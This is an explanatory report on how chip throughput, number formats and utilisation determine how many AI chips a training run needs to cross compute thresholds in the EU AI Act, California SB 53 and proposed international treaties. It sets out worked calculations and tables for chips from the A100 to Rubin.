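# How Faster AI Chips Reduce the Number Needed to Reach a Training-Compute Threshold

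## How a compute threshold becomes a number of chips

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations that a law or treaty uses to single out large AI training runs. Depending on the rule, a developer must report a run above the threshold or accept monitoring of it. Some proposed treaties would prohibit such runs. The best-known thresholds are 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California law.

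Training operations run on AI chips, the specialised processors in data centres, and inspectors can count these chips. Enforcing a threshold therefore means converting a number of operations into a number of chips. The arithmetic is simple, but the number of chips falls with each new generation because newer chips perform more operations per second while the threshold stays the same.

### Operations, speed and number formats

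Training a model means showing it a large amount of data and gradually adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations performed during training. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation.

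FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures a chip's speed, while FLOP is the total number of operations. Heim and Koessler give the example of NVIDIA's A100, an older chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At full speed, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. It would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once.

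A chip's speed depends on the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number 16. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic less precise but requires less circuitry and less memory traffic, so the chip performs more operations per second. The common 16-bit formats are BF16 and FP16, the 8-bit format is FP8, and the 4-bit format is FP4, of which NVIDIA has its own version, NVFP4. NVIDIA's H100, a 2022 chip now used as a standard unit of comparison, performs up to 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers.

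These figures are peak throughput, the maximum speed the maker states for each number format. The 989 trillion figure excludes the extra speed NVIDIA advertises for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. Real training runs are slower because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and some break down during the run. Utilisation is the share of peak throughput that a run achieves. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 396 trillion useful 16-bit FLOP/s.

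### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, but a limit on training compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate compute before the model exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours halting work on superintelligent AI, points out that nobody can measure a model's capabilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one.

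Training compute is simple to estimate for most language models. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives an approximation for large "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word). The approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and one with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^26. The developer chooses both numbers in advance. The guidelines accept an estimate within 30% of the true figure, partly because a developer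 may have to make it before training ends.

California's Senate Bill 53 addresses the same concern. It directs a state agency to review the definition of a "frontier model" every year and to consider how well developers can tell "before beginning to train" whether the law will cover them. The bill's text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws.

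Heim and Koessler give other reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. It is easy to calculate, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it rises with the cost of training, so thresholds mainly burden rich companies. Heim and Koessler also rely on scaling laws, the observed tendency of a model's prediction errors to shrink as training compute grows. Models that predict better are usually more capable, and so have more potential for harm.

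Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, thinks that link is too loose to build policy on, because small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, because of better data and training methods. She also points out that neither the American nor the European policy includes a reason for its particular number. Developers can also get more out of a training run that stays under the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to do this, from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model answers questions.

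Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy. They want regulators to use it as a first filter, then test the finished model and use the results to decide which safeguards the developer needs. This works well for a law that mostly requires reports and evaluations, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork. It works less well for a treaty that bans training above the threshold, because then there is no finished model to test.

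### The thresholds in force and under discussion

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change this threshold, but it was still 10^25 in the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 (European Parliament, *AI Act* timeline, 2025), and enforcement began a year later. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

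California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York has amended its RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. In November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom proposed going further, with emergency shutdown powers and mandatory outside oversight (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

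The 10^26 figure first appeared in US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to notify the federal government of training runs above that size. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Proposed treaties go beyond reporting. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting training above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They set the limit well below the compute used for today's most capable systems because nobody knows how much a dangerous model would take. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared this plan with three others from 2025: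 *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Some of these plans also limit the speed of computing clusters, in FLOP/s, but the table gives only limits on total FLOP.

| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation | In force |
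| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency reports; large developers must also publish a safety framework | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Prohibition; monitoring starts at 10^22 | Proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Prohibition | Proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | Prohibition; licensing starts at 10^25 | Proposal |
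| Aguirre | 10^27 | Prohibition; licensing starts at 10^25 | Proposal |

The threshold in the strictest ban is a thousand times lower than in the loosest, so the choice of threshold can affect the number of chips needed far more than any single improvement in chips.

### From operations to chips

Suppose that a chip has a peak throughput of P FLOP/s and that the training run achieves a utilisation of u. The chip then performs P × u useful operations every second. Over a run of T seconds it performs P × u × T, and N such chips together perform N × P × u × T. The run reaches the threshold, C, when this total equals C:

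N × P × u × T = C

Dividing both sides by P × u × T gives the number of chips:

**N = C / (P × u × T)**

Take a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a run of 180 days, and H100s working with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation.

1. Each chip performs 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 = 3.956 × 10^14 FLOP every second.
2. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so 180 days is 15,552,000 seconds.
3. Over the whole run, one chip performs 3.956 × 10^14 × 15,552,000, or about 6.15 × 10^21 FLOP.
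4. Dividing 10^26 by 6.15 × 10^21 gives about 16,250 chips.

N is proportional to C. On the same assumptions, 10^27 FLOP takes about 162,500 H100s, 10^25 takes about 1,625, and 10^24 takes 163. Two H100s would be enough to pass 10^22 FLOP, where Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin.

The other terms are in the denominator, so raising any of them lowers the chip count. A developer training for a full year could reach 10^26 with about 8,000 H100s, while one with only 90 days would need 32,500. Raising utilisation from 40% to 50% in the original example lowers the count to about 13,000.

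Now double P and leave utilisation alone. The 180-day run needs half as many chips, about 8,130. Alternatively, the developer can keep all 16,250 and finish in 90 days. The reason is that the formula fixes only the product of chips and time:

N × T = C / (P × u)

For the H100 example, this product is about 2.9 million chip-days. A chip twice as fast cuts it to about 1.5 million, so the developer can use fewer chips, finish the run sooner, or do some of each. An inspector would then have a smaller installation to find, less time to find it, or both.

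Regulators use the same relation in reverse to calculate how much compute a training run has used. The European Commission writes it as C = N · L · H · U, where L is the length of the run and H is peak performance. In one of its examples, a model trained for 370,000 H100-hours at an assumed utilisation of 50% used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Utilisation is the least certain of these inputs. In *Thomson* (2026), developers used the Commission's method to show that their family of language models was below the EU threshold. Their largest model took about 88,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA B200s, which would have been 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP at full speed. They estimated the actual total at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies an average utilisation of about 65%. If they had assumed a flat 30%, as a cautious developer might, their estimate would have been less than half as large.

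A chip count can also depend on an unstated choice of number format. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. With 16-bit numbers, the formula gives that result only at 100% utilisation, which is unrealistic. The institute probably assumed 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, which gives the same speed, as Scher and colleagues, who work there, did in their cost estimates. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, the same 16 chips would take five years.

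### Declared and undeclared chips

Existing laws rely mostly on the compute figures that developers report. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical means of checking these figures. But a treaty between rival states would need a verification regime, meaning the inspections, records and surveillance by which the parties check one another's compliance.

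In the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, owners bring most existing chips under control by declaring them when the agreement begins. Inspectors can then monitor what those chips do, but they have to find undeclared chips before they can monitor them. A party that keeps at least N chips hidden for the length of a training run can cross the threshold without using any declared chips.

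## How far the number of chips has fallen, and why

A 180-day training run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation takes about 51,500 of NVIDIA's A100 chips, released in 2020, or about 460 of its current chip, Rubin. This 112-fold fall in six years compares 16-bit arithmetic on the A100 with 4-bit arithmetic on Rubin. With 16-bit arithmetic on both, the run would take about 4,020 Rubins, a 13-fold fall.

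### Peak throughput by chip and number format

The table gives peak throughput in petaFLOPS, or thousand trillion (10^15) FLOP/s. A dash means the maker lists no speed for that format.

| Chip | Year | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 2020 | 0.312 | – | – |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 0.989 | 1.979 | – |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 2024 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |
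| Google TPU v7 | 2025 | 2.3 | 4.6 | – |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.75 | – | – |

A GB200 is a module with two AI chips and an ordinary processor, but the table gives the speed of one AI chip. The last three rows are for the newest Google, AMD and Huawei chips in the sales data of Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, and use figures the three companies have published. The sales data end in 2025, and AMD has since released performance figures for a successor, the MI455X.

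Many of NVIDIA's advertised speeds are higher than those in the table because they include the gain from skipping zeros, known as sparsity. For example, NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, but states in a datasheet footnote that the speeds are half as high without sparsity (NVIDIA, 2024). *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that hardly anyone used sparsity because forcing half the values to zero made models less accurate (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). The lower, "dense" speed is therefore the right one for estimating how many chips a training run needs.

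NVIDIA lists the GB200 at 10,000 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, but that figure is for the whole two-chip module with sparsity. Halving it for the two chips and again for sparsity gives 2,500 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which matches the single-chip figure from SemiAnalysis. Using NVIDIA's figure as the dense speed of one chip would underestimate the number of chips needed by a factor of four.

NVIDIA lists Rubin's NVFP4 speed as 35 petaFLOP/s for training and 50 for inference (running a finished model). The higher speed relies on a feature whose benefit depends on how many zeros the chip finds in the data. Using the inference speed would reduce the number of chips needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run from 460 to about 320. Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt the feature will work well even for inference.

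### Chips needed for 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

The formula N = C / (P × u × T) converts these speeds into chip counts. One Rubin training in NVFP4 at 40% utilisation performs 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP per second, or about 2.18 × 10^23 over 180 days. Dividing 10^26 FLOP by that gives 459 chips. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Chip and format | Chips for 10^25 | Chips for 10^26 | Fall from the A100 |
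|---|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 5,150 | 51,500 | – |
| H100, BF16 | 1,625 | 16,250 | 3.2 times |
| H100, FP8 | 812 | 8,120 | 6.3 times |
| GB200, BF16 | 643 | 6,430 | 8 times |
| GB200, FP8 | 322 | 3,215 | 16 times |
| GB200, FP4 | 161 | 1,610 | 32 times |
| Rubin, BF16 | 402 | 4,020 | 13 times |
| Rubin, FP8 | 92 | 920 | 56 times |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 46 | 460 | 112 times |

All these counts assume the same utilisation in every format, which real training runs may not achieve. A 10^26 run would take about 3,480 of Google's TPU v7 or 3,200 of AMD's MI355X in FP8, close to the figure for the GB200. It would take about 21,400 of Huawei's Ascend 910C in BF16, more than with the H100.

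The gains in 16-bit speed have shrunk with each generation. The H100 was 3.2 times as fast as the A100, the GB200 was 2.5 times as fast as the H100, and Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as the GB200. In FP8, the gain grew from 2.5 times between the H100 and the GB200 to 3.5 times between the GB200 and Rubin. A developer who stays with BF16 therefore gains much less speed from Rubin than one who has moved to lower-precision formats.

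NVIDIA forecasts an even larger saving. It projects that training a model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month will take a quarter as many Rubin chips as GB200s. The speeds in the table account for at most a 3.5-fold saving if both chips use the same number format, so NVIDIA must be assuming better utilisation on Rubin, a shorter number format, or both.

### Where the 112-fold fall comes from

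Three changes multiply together to give the fall from the A100 in BF16 to Rubin in NVFP4.

| Change | Factor |
|---|---|
| Two dies per package instead of one | 2 |
| More 16-bit operations per die | 6.4 |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 8.75 |
| All three | 112 |

A die is a single piece of silicon. Its size is limited because the equipment that prints circuits onto silicon can cover only a certain area at a time. NVIDIA builds Rubin from two dies of about the maximum size, connects them with a fast link, and sells the pair as one chip. The H100 has one die, while the GB200, like Rubin, has two large dies per chip. The second die accounts for most of the 2.5-fold gain in 16-bit speed from the H100 to the GB200, since each GB200 die is only about 1.26 times as fast as an H100.

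This factor of two comes partly from how people count chips. In 2025 NVIDIA planned to count each die as a separate processor and called the 72-package Rubin rack "NVL144". According to Chu and colleagues, NVIDIA went back to counting packages in late December. Counting dies would double the number of Rubins in every row and reduce the fall from 112-fold to 56-fold.

The 6.4-fold gain per die came mostly from doing more arithmetic in each block of the chip. These blocks, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, contain the arithmetic circuits. The A100 has 108 of them, according to a presentation from ALCF (2021), the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, and each Rubin die has 112, so almost none of the gain came from adding blocks. Clock speed, the number of cycles the circuits run per second, rose by a factor of about 1.7. ALCF's figures imply about 1.41 billion cycles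 per second for the A100, and Chu and colleagues give 2.38 billion for Rubin. The remaining factor of about 3.7 came from each block doing more 16-bit arithmetic per cycle.

Smaller transistors made room for those extra circuits. The A100 has 54 billion transistors, made with a process that the industry calls 7-nanometre. Rubin has 336 billion across its two dies, made with a 3-nanometre process. Each die has 168 billion, about three times as many as the A100.

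Newer chips also draw more power, so electricity use has fallen less than the number of chips. NVIDIA rates the A100 at up to 400 watts, and Chu and colleagues put Rubin at up to 2,300. The 51,500 A100s would draw about 21 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. The 460 Rubins would draw about 1 megawatt, a 20-fold reduction. The 4,020 Rubins needed with BF16 would draw about 9 megawatts, nearly half as much as the A100s.

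### Why shorter numbers allow more operations

Multiplying two numbers by hand means multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other and adding up the results. This takes 16 single-digit multiplications for a pair of four-digit numbers, but only four for a pair of two-digit numbers. A chip does the same with binary digits.

Floating-point formats use some of their bits for the sign and for the exponent, which sets the size of the number. Only the remaining digits, the significand, go through this long multiplication. BF16 has an eight-digit significand, counting a leading 1 that the format does not store. A common version of FP8 has four digits, and FP4 has two. Multiplying two significands therefore takes 64 digit-by-digit products in BF16, 16 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. The chip also has to add the exponents and keep a running total in a longer format, so the whole circuit shrinks by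 a smaller factor. Even so, many more short multipliers fit in the same area.

The chip also has to bring the numbers to the multipliers, and wires that carry one 16-bit number at a time can carry two 8-bit or four 4-bit numbers. This limit helps explain why speeds have usually only doubled with each halving of number length, although the multipliers themselves shrink by more than half. The GB200 follows this pattern exactly, with 2.5, 5 and 10 thousand trillion FLOP/s at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The A100 does too, with integers in place of FP8 and FP4. NVIDIA lists 312 trillion operations per second in BF16, 624 trillion with 8-bit integers and 1,248 trillion with 4-bit integers. Moving fewer bits also saves energy, as *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) points out about a 3-bit storage format on Rubin.

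A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, which is very few for a large calculation. NVFP4 extends the range by giving each group of 16 numbers a shared scale factor, so one group can cover tiny values while the next covers large ones. The scale factor takes up 8 bits, which raises storage from 4 to 4.5 bits per number.

Rubin's speed more than quadruples between BF16 and FP8, from 4 to 17.5, instead of doubling. This is because of its tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices (grids of numbers). Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication. To get each entry in the result, a tensor core multiplies the numbers in a row of one matrix by those in a column of the other and adds the products. It does this in pieces, and each piece is twice as long on Rubin as on the GB200. *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, from Tom's Hardware, explains an NVIDIA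 example in which a calculation that takes four passes on the GB200's architecture takes two on Rubin.

According to Chu and colleagues, NVIDIA doubled the width for FP8 and FP4 but left the BF16 circuits unchanged. They attribute this to NVIDIA's belief that most training and inference will move to the shorter formats. Wider BF16 units were physically possible, but BF16 multipliers are the largest of the three, and doubling their number would also have required delivering twice as many 16-bit numbers in every cycle. NVIDIA used the space for the shorter formats instead. At the Hot Chips conference, the company described dedicated silicon for low-precision operations, as covered in ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

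Rubin's advertised speed agrees with the figures from Chu and colleagues. The chip has 224 streaming multiprocessors, and each performs 32,768 FP4 multiplications and the same number of additions per cycle. At 2.38 billion cycles per second, the total is 224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.38 × 10^9, or about 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the 35 thousand trillion that NVIDIA lists.

The same figures explain the speedup from the GB200 to Rubin. Rubin has 1.4 times as many streaming multiprocessors and a clock 1.25 times as fast, which together give a factor of 1.75. In FP8 and FP4, the width also doubles, which raises the factor to 3.5. In BF16 the width does not double, and Rubin's listed speed is 1.6 times the GB200's, slightly less than the 1.75 that the multiprocessor count and clock would suggest.

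Shortening numbers from 16 bits to 4 usually makes a chip four times as fast, but on Rubin the gain is 8.75-fold. The extra factor of 2.2 comes mainly from NVIDIA's decision to widen only the circuits for short numbers. If it had also widened the BF16 circuits, Rubin's 16-bit speed would be about twice as high. The number of chips needed would still have fallen 112-fold in total since the A100, but a developer using BF16 would need only about 2,000 Rubins for 10^26 FLOP.

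### What a single rack can do

NVIDIA sells Rubin chips in racks, which are cabinets of 72 chips that share a fast internal network. One rack has a peak throughput of 2.52 × 10^18 FLOP/s in NVFP4. At 40% utilisation, it takes about 115 days to perform 10^25 FLOP.

| Format on one Rubin rack | Days to 10^24 FLOP | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 | 11.5 | 115 | 1,150 |
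| FP8 | 23 | 230 | 2,300 |
| BF16 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

In NVFP4, a single cabinet could cross the EU's threshold in less than four months and the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose in under two weeks. Even in BF16, it would reach the 10^24 limit in just over three months. They want monitoring to begin at 10^22 FLOP, which the cabinet would reach in about a day in BF16 and less than three hours in NVFP4.

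A rack of 72 GB200 chips would take about 400 days to reach 10^25 FLOP in FP4, and 72 H100s would take about 11 years in BF16. So until recently, nobody could cross that threshold in a practical time with one rack. One Rubin rack is still too slow for 10^26 FLOP, which would take it more than three years even in NVFP4. About six and a half Rubin racks could do it in 180 days.

Large data centres have far more racks than this. NVIDIA is working with a company called Noetra on a Japanese site with 27,500 Rubins, or about 380 racks. At 40% utilisation, a site of that size could reach 10^26 FLOP in about three days with NVFP4, six with FP8 or 26 with BF16.

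### Measured trends in chip performance

Comparing two NVIDIA chips gives only a rough idea of the pace of change. Epoch AI publishes several growth rates based on many chips, but the rates measure different things.

| Growth per year | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| 1.36 times | 16-bit peak throughput of machine-learning hardware |
| 1.6 times | 16-bit peak throughput per chip in leading AI supercomputers since 2019 |
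| 1.8 times | The same, using each chip's fastest format among 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit |
| 1.49 times | Performance per dollar of AI chips sold since 2023 |
| 2.5 times | Total computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter |

The number of chips needed to reach a fixed threshold depends on throughput per chip, so only the top three rows are directly relevant. The rate of 1.36 per year, which Epoch AI equates to a doubling every 2.3 years, covers the chips that makers produce. Epoch AI notes that tensor cores and special number formats have brought improvements beyond this rate.

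The rates of 1.6 and 1.8 cover chips in use. For these, Epoch AI looked at 57 supercomputers that were among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating. Owners of such machines buy the best chips available, so these rates are the better guide to what a well-funded developer would use. They are less useful for a hidden cluster, which might contain older chips.

From the A100 to Rubin, the 16-bit throughput of NVIDIA's chips grew by about 1.5 times a year, which fits these trends. Including the move to NVFP4, a 4-bit format, throughput grew by about 2.2 times a year, faster than any of Epoch AI's rates for throughput per chip. Epoch AI's rates don't include 4-bit formats, so they understate how fast the number of chips needed has fallen for a developer who can train with those formats.

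Small differences between these rates compound. Suppose a run needs 10,000 chips today. If throughput per chip grows by a factor of 1.36 a year, the same run will need about 2,150 chips in five years. At 1.6 it will need about 950, and at 1.8 about 530. At 2.2 it will need fewer than 200, although that rate includes a move from 16 bits to 4 that developers cannot repeat.

Performance per dollar understates gains in speed per chip because newer chips cost more. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300, an upgraded GB200, has about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 at 5.5 times the price, after inflation. The number of chips needed for a given job therefore fell much faster than their total cost. Epoch's series can also understate gains in speed because it measures total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that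 runs four times as fast with numbers a quarter as long shows no improvement on that measure, even though a quarter as many chips would reach a threshold in FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports 2.5-fold growth in computing power sold, which reflects both faster chips and higher sales. This figure shows how quickly the world's stock of computing power is growing, but not the minimum number of chips needed for one training run.

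So far, developers have used faster chips to train larger models, and have also bought more chips. The number of chips in the leading supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, as fast as the performance of each chip. The largest installations have therefore become bigger and easier to notice, even though fewer chips are now needed to cross a fixed threshold.

NVIDIA's plans suggest that the number of chips needed will fall further. TechSpot reports that a later version of Rubin will have four large dies, and according to Ibarra and colleagues, the next architecture, Feynman, will stack silicon in three dimensions.

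## Whether training runs can use the advertised speed

Peak speeds overstate how far chip counts have fallen, mainly because training runs use only a small part of the extra speed that 4-bit arithmetic offers. At peak speeds, one Rubin in NVFP4 replaces 18 H100s in FP8. Measured speeds suggest that, so far, one Rubin replaces about seven H100s.

### Measured utilisation

A utilisation percentage depends on which peak speed it is measured against. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, a 2026 paper on the power use of training, uses the peak for the run's number format, as do the percentages below. Many developers use the 16-bit peak whatever the format. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained in FP8 on H100s, reports 585 trillion FLOP/s per chip as about 60% utilisation. That is a share of the 16-bit (BF16) peak, and the same speed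 is only about 30% of the FP8 peak. Combining the 60% figure with the FP8 peak would therefore give an estimate of half as many chips as the run needed. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) also measures its 4-bit runs against the BF16 peak.

NVIDIA's *Performance* pages list measured speeds for several well-known models. Dividing a measured speed by the chip's peak speed gives the utilisation. The GB300 has the same FP8 peak as the GB200, but its NVFP4 peak is 15 petaFLOP/s instead of 10.

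| Model | Chip and format | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100, FP8 | 822 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GB200, FP8 | 2,129 | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GB200, NVFP4 | 2,944 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GB300, FP8 | 2,646 | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GB300, NVFP4 | 3,575 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200, FP8 | 1,292 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB300, FP8 | 1,648 | 33% |
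| GPT-OSS 120B | H100, BF16 | 158 | 16% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200, BF16 | 433 | 17% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | GB300, FP8 | 831 | 17% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | GB300, NVFP4 | 864 | 6% |

Training runs can use about as large a share of peak speed on newer chips as on older ones when the number format stays the same. On Llama, utilisation in FP8 was about the same on the GB200 as on the H100, and higher on the GB300. Utilisation dropped when NVIDIA switched to 4-bit numbers. On Nemotron 3 Super, training was only 4% faster in NVFP4 than in FP8, although the chip's peak speed is three times as high in NVFP4.

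NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* compares training speed in three number formats on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A GB200 reached 1,165 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, 1,547 in FP8 and 1,850 in NVFP4. Peak speed quadruples from BF16 to NVFP4, but measured speed rose by only 59%, so utilisation fell from 47% of peak speed to about 19%.

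The type of model also affects how much of the advertised speed a training run can use. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, while the other three models in the table are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Mixtures of experts do less arithmetic for the amount of data they move, so the chips spend more time waiting for data.

Those figures come from short benchmark runs by the chips' maker. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% of the BF16 peak during steady training on NVIDIA's B300, a close relative of the GB300, and an average of 18% when the slow period after each restart is included. Thomson's developers estimated about 65% of the 16-bit peak on B200s, so the share of peak speed reached in real training runs varies more than threefold.

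### What keeps chips below their peak

Chips that train one model together constantly exchange results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that one common way of splitting a model loses 10–15% of the time at 64 chips. Another way is to arrange the chips in a pipeline, where each group handles some of the model's layers. With four stages, chips sit idle for 15–25% of the time while the pipeline fills and empties. On a 512-chip cluster, assigning work to machines at random can congest the network and make training take two to three times as long.

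These losses grow with the number of chips. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 benchmark, 256 GB300s trained DeepSeek-V3 to a set accuracy in 33.4 minutes, while 8,192 took 2.0 minutes. Training was only about 17 times as fast with 32 times as many chips. Communication probably explains only part of this, because larger clusters usually process more examples between updates, and the model learns less from each example. Still, a developer who needs only a few hundred chips avoids much of the loss that comes with using thousands.

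Memory traffic separately limits training speed, because faster arithmetic circuits don't help while a chip is waiting for data from its memory. In FP8, the GB300 trains DeepSeek-V3 28% faster than the GB200, although the two have the same peak speed. NVIDIA attributes this to the GB300's larger memory and higher power budget. A training run also needs enough chips to fit the model and its training data structures in memory.

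Better software can recover some of the lost speed. For DeepSeek-V3 on the GB200, NVIDIA reported 606 trillion FLOP/s in early results and 1,292 trillion in its June 2026 figures. This more than halved the number of GB200s needed for a given run of this kind, without any change to the chip. On the GB300, NVIDIA's engineers raised speed by 27% in three months of software work, partly by overlapping communication with arithmetic, balancing the pipeline stages and moving attention (the step that relates each token to the others) from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

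### Evidence that low-precision training works

The evidence suggests that 4-bit training produces good models, at least up to several times 10^24 FLOP. Its low utilisation therefore matters more than it would if the models were bad and nobody used it.

FP8 came first. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 in 2024. The run used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, an export version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed (both figures are from *The Rubin Era*, a blog post on NVIDIA's new chips). NVIDIA's measurements imply about 2.6 × 10^11 FLOP per token for this model, so the run used about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and averaged roughly 19% of the chips' peak FP8 speed. FP8 has since become common. ZGCM-1 is a 2026 example, with about 4.2 trillion tokens in its main training phase.

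NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports the first long test of training with 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model in the 4-bit NVFP4 format on 10 trillion tokens, about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and trained the same model in 8-bit FP8 for comparison. The NVFP4 model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run, but the gap widened to slightly above 1.5% near the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did worse on coding, with 56.7% against 59.5%, but NVIDIA suspects this difference was noise in the test.

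The largest 4-bit training run NVIDIA knows of is its own *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a mixture of experts trained on 20 trillion tokens, with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. The standard approximation of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token puts the run at about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. This is more than six times the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues propose, and about two-thirds of the EU threshold. At the speed NVIDIA measured for this model on GB300s in FP8, about 360 chips could process those tokens in 180 days.

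Training a second model of that size in BF16 would have been very expensive, so NVIDIA instead took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them to BF16, and trained each on 74 billion more tokens. On average, the NVFP4 model's loss was less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. Training became unstable late in the run, but the BF16 copy taken at 16 trillion tokens showed the same pattern, so rounding errors at that point were probably not the cause. The test cannot rule out harm from that copy's earlier 4-bit training.

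NVIDIA sells the chips, so outside tests are useful. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) tested models with up to 7 billion parameters. Loss was 0.94% higher with NVIDIA's method than with BF16, and an improved method reduced the gap to 0.59%. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared methods on medium-sized models and cautions that its conclusions may not carry over to larger production runs.

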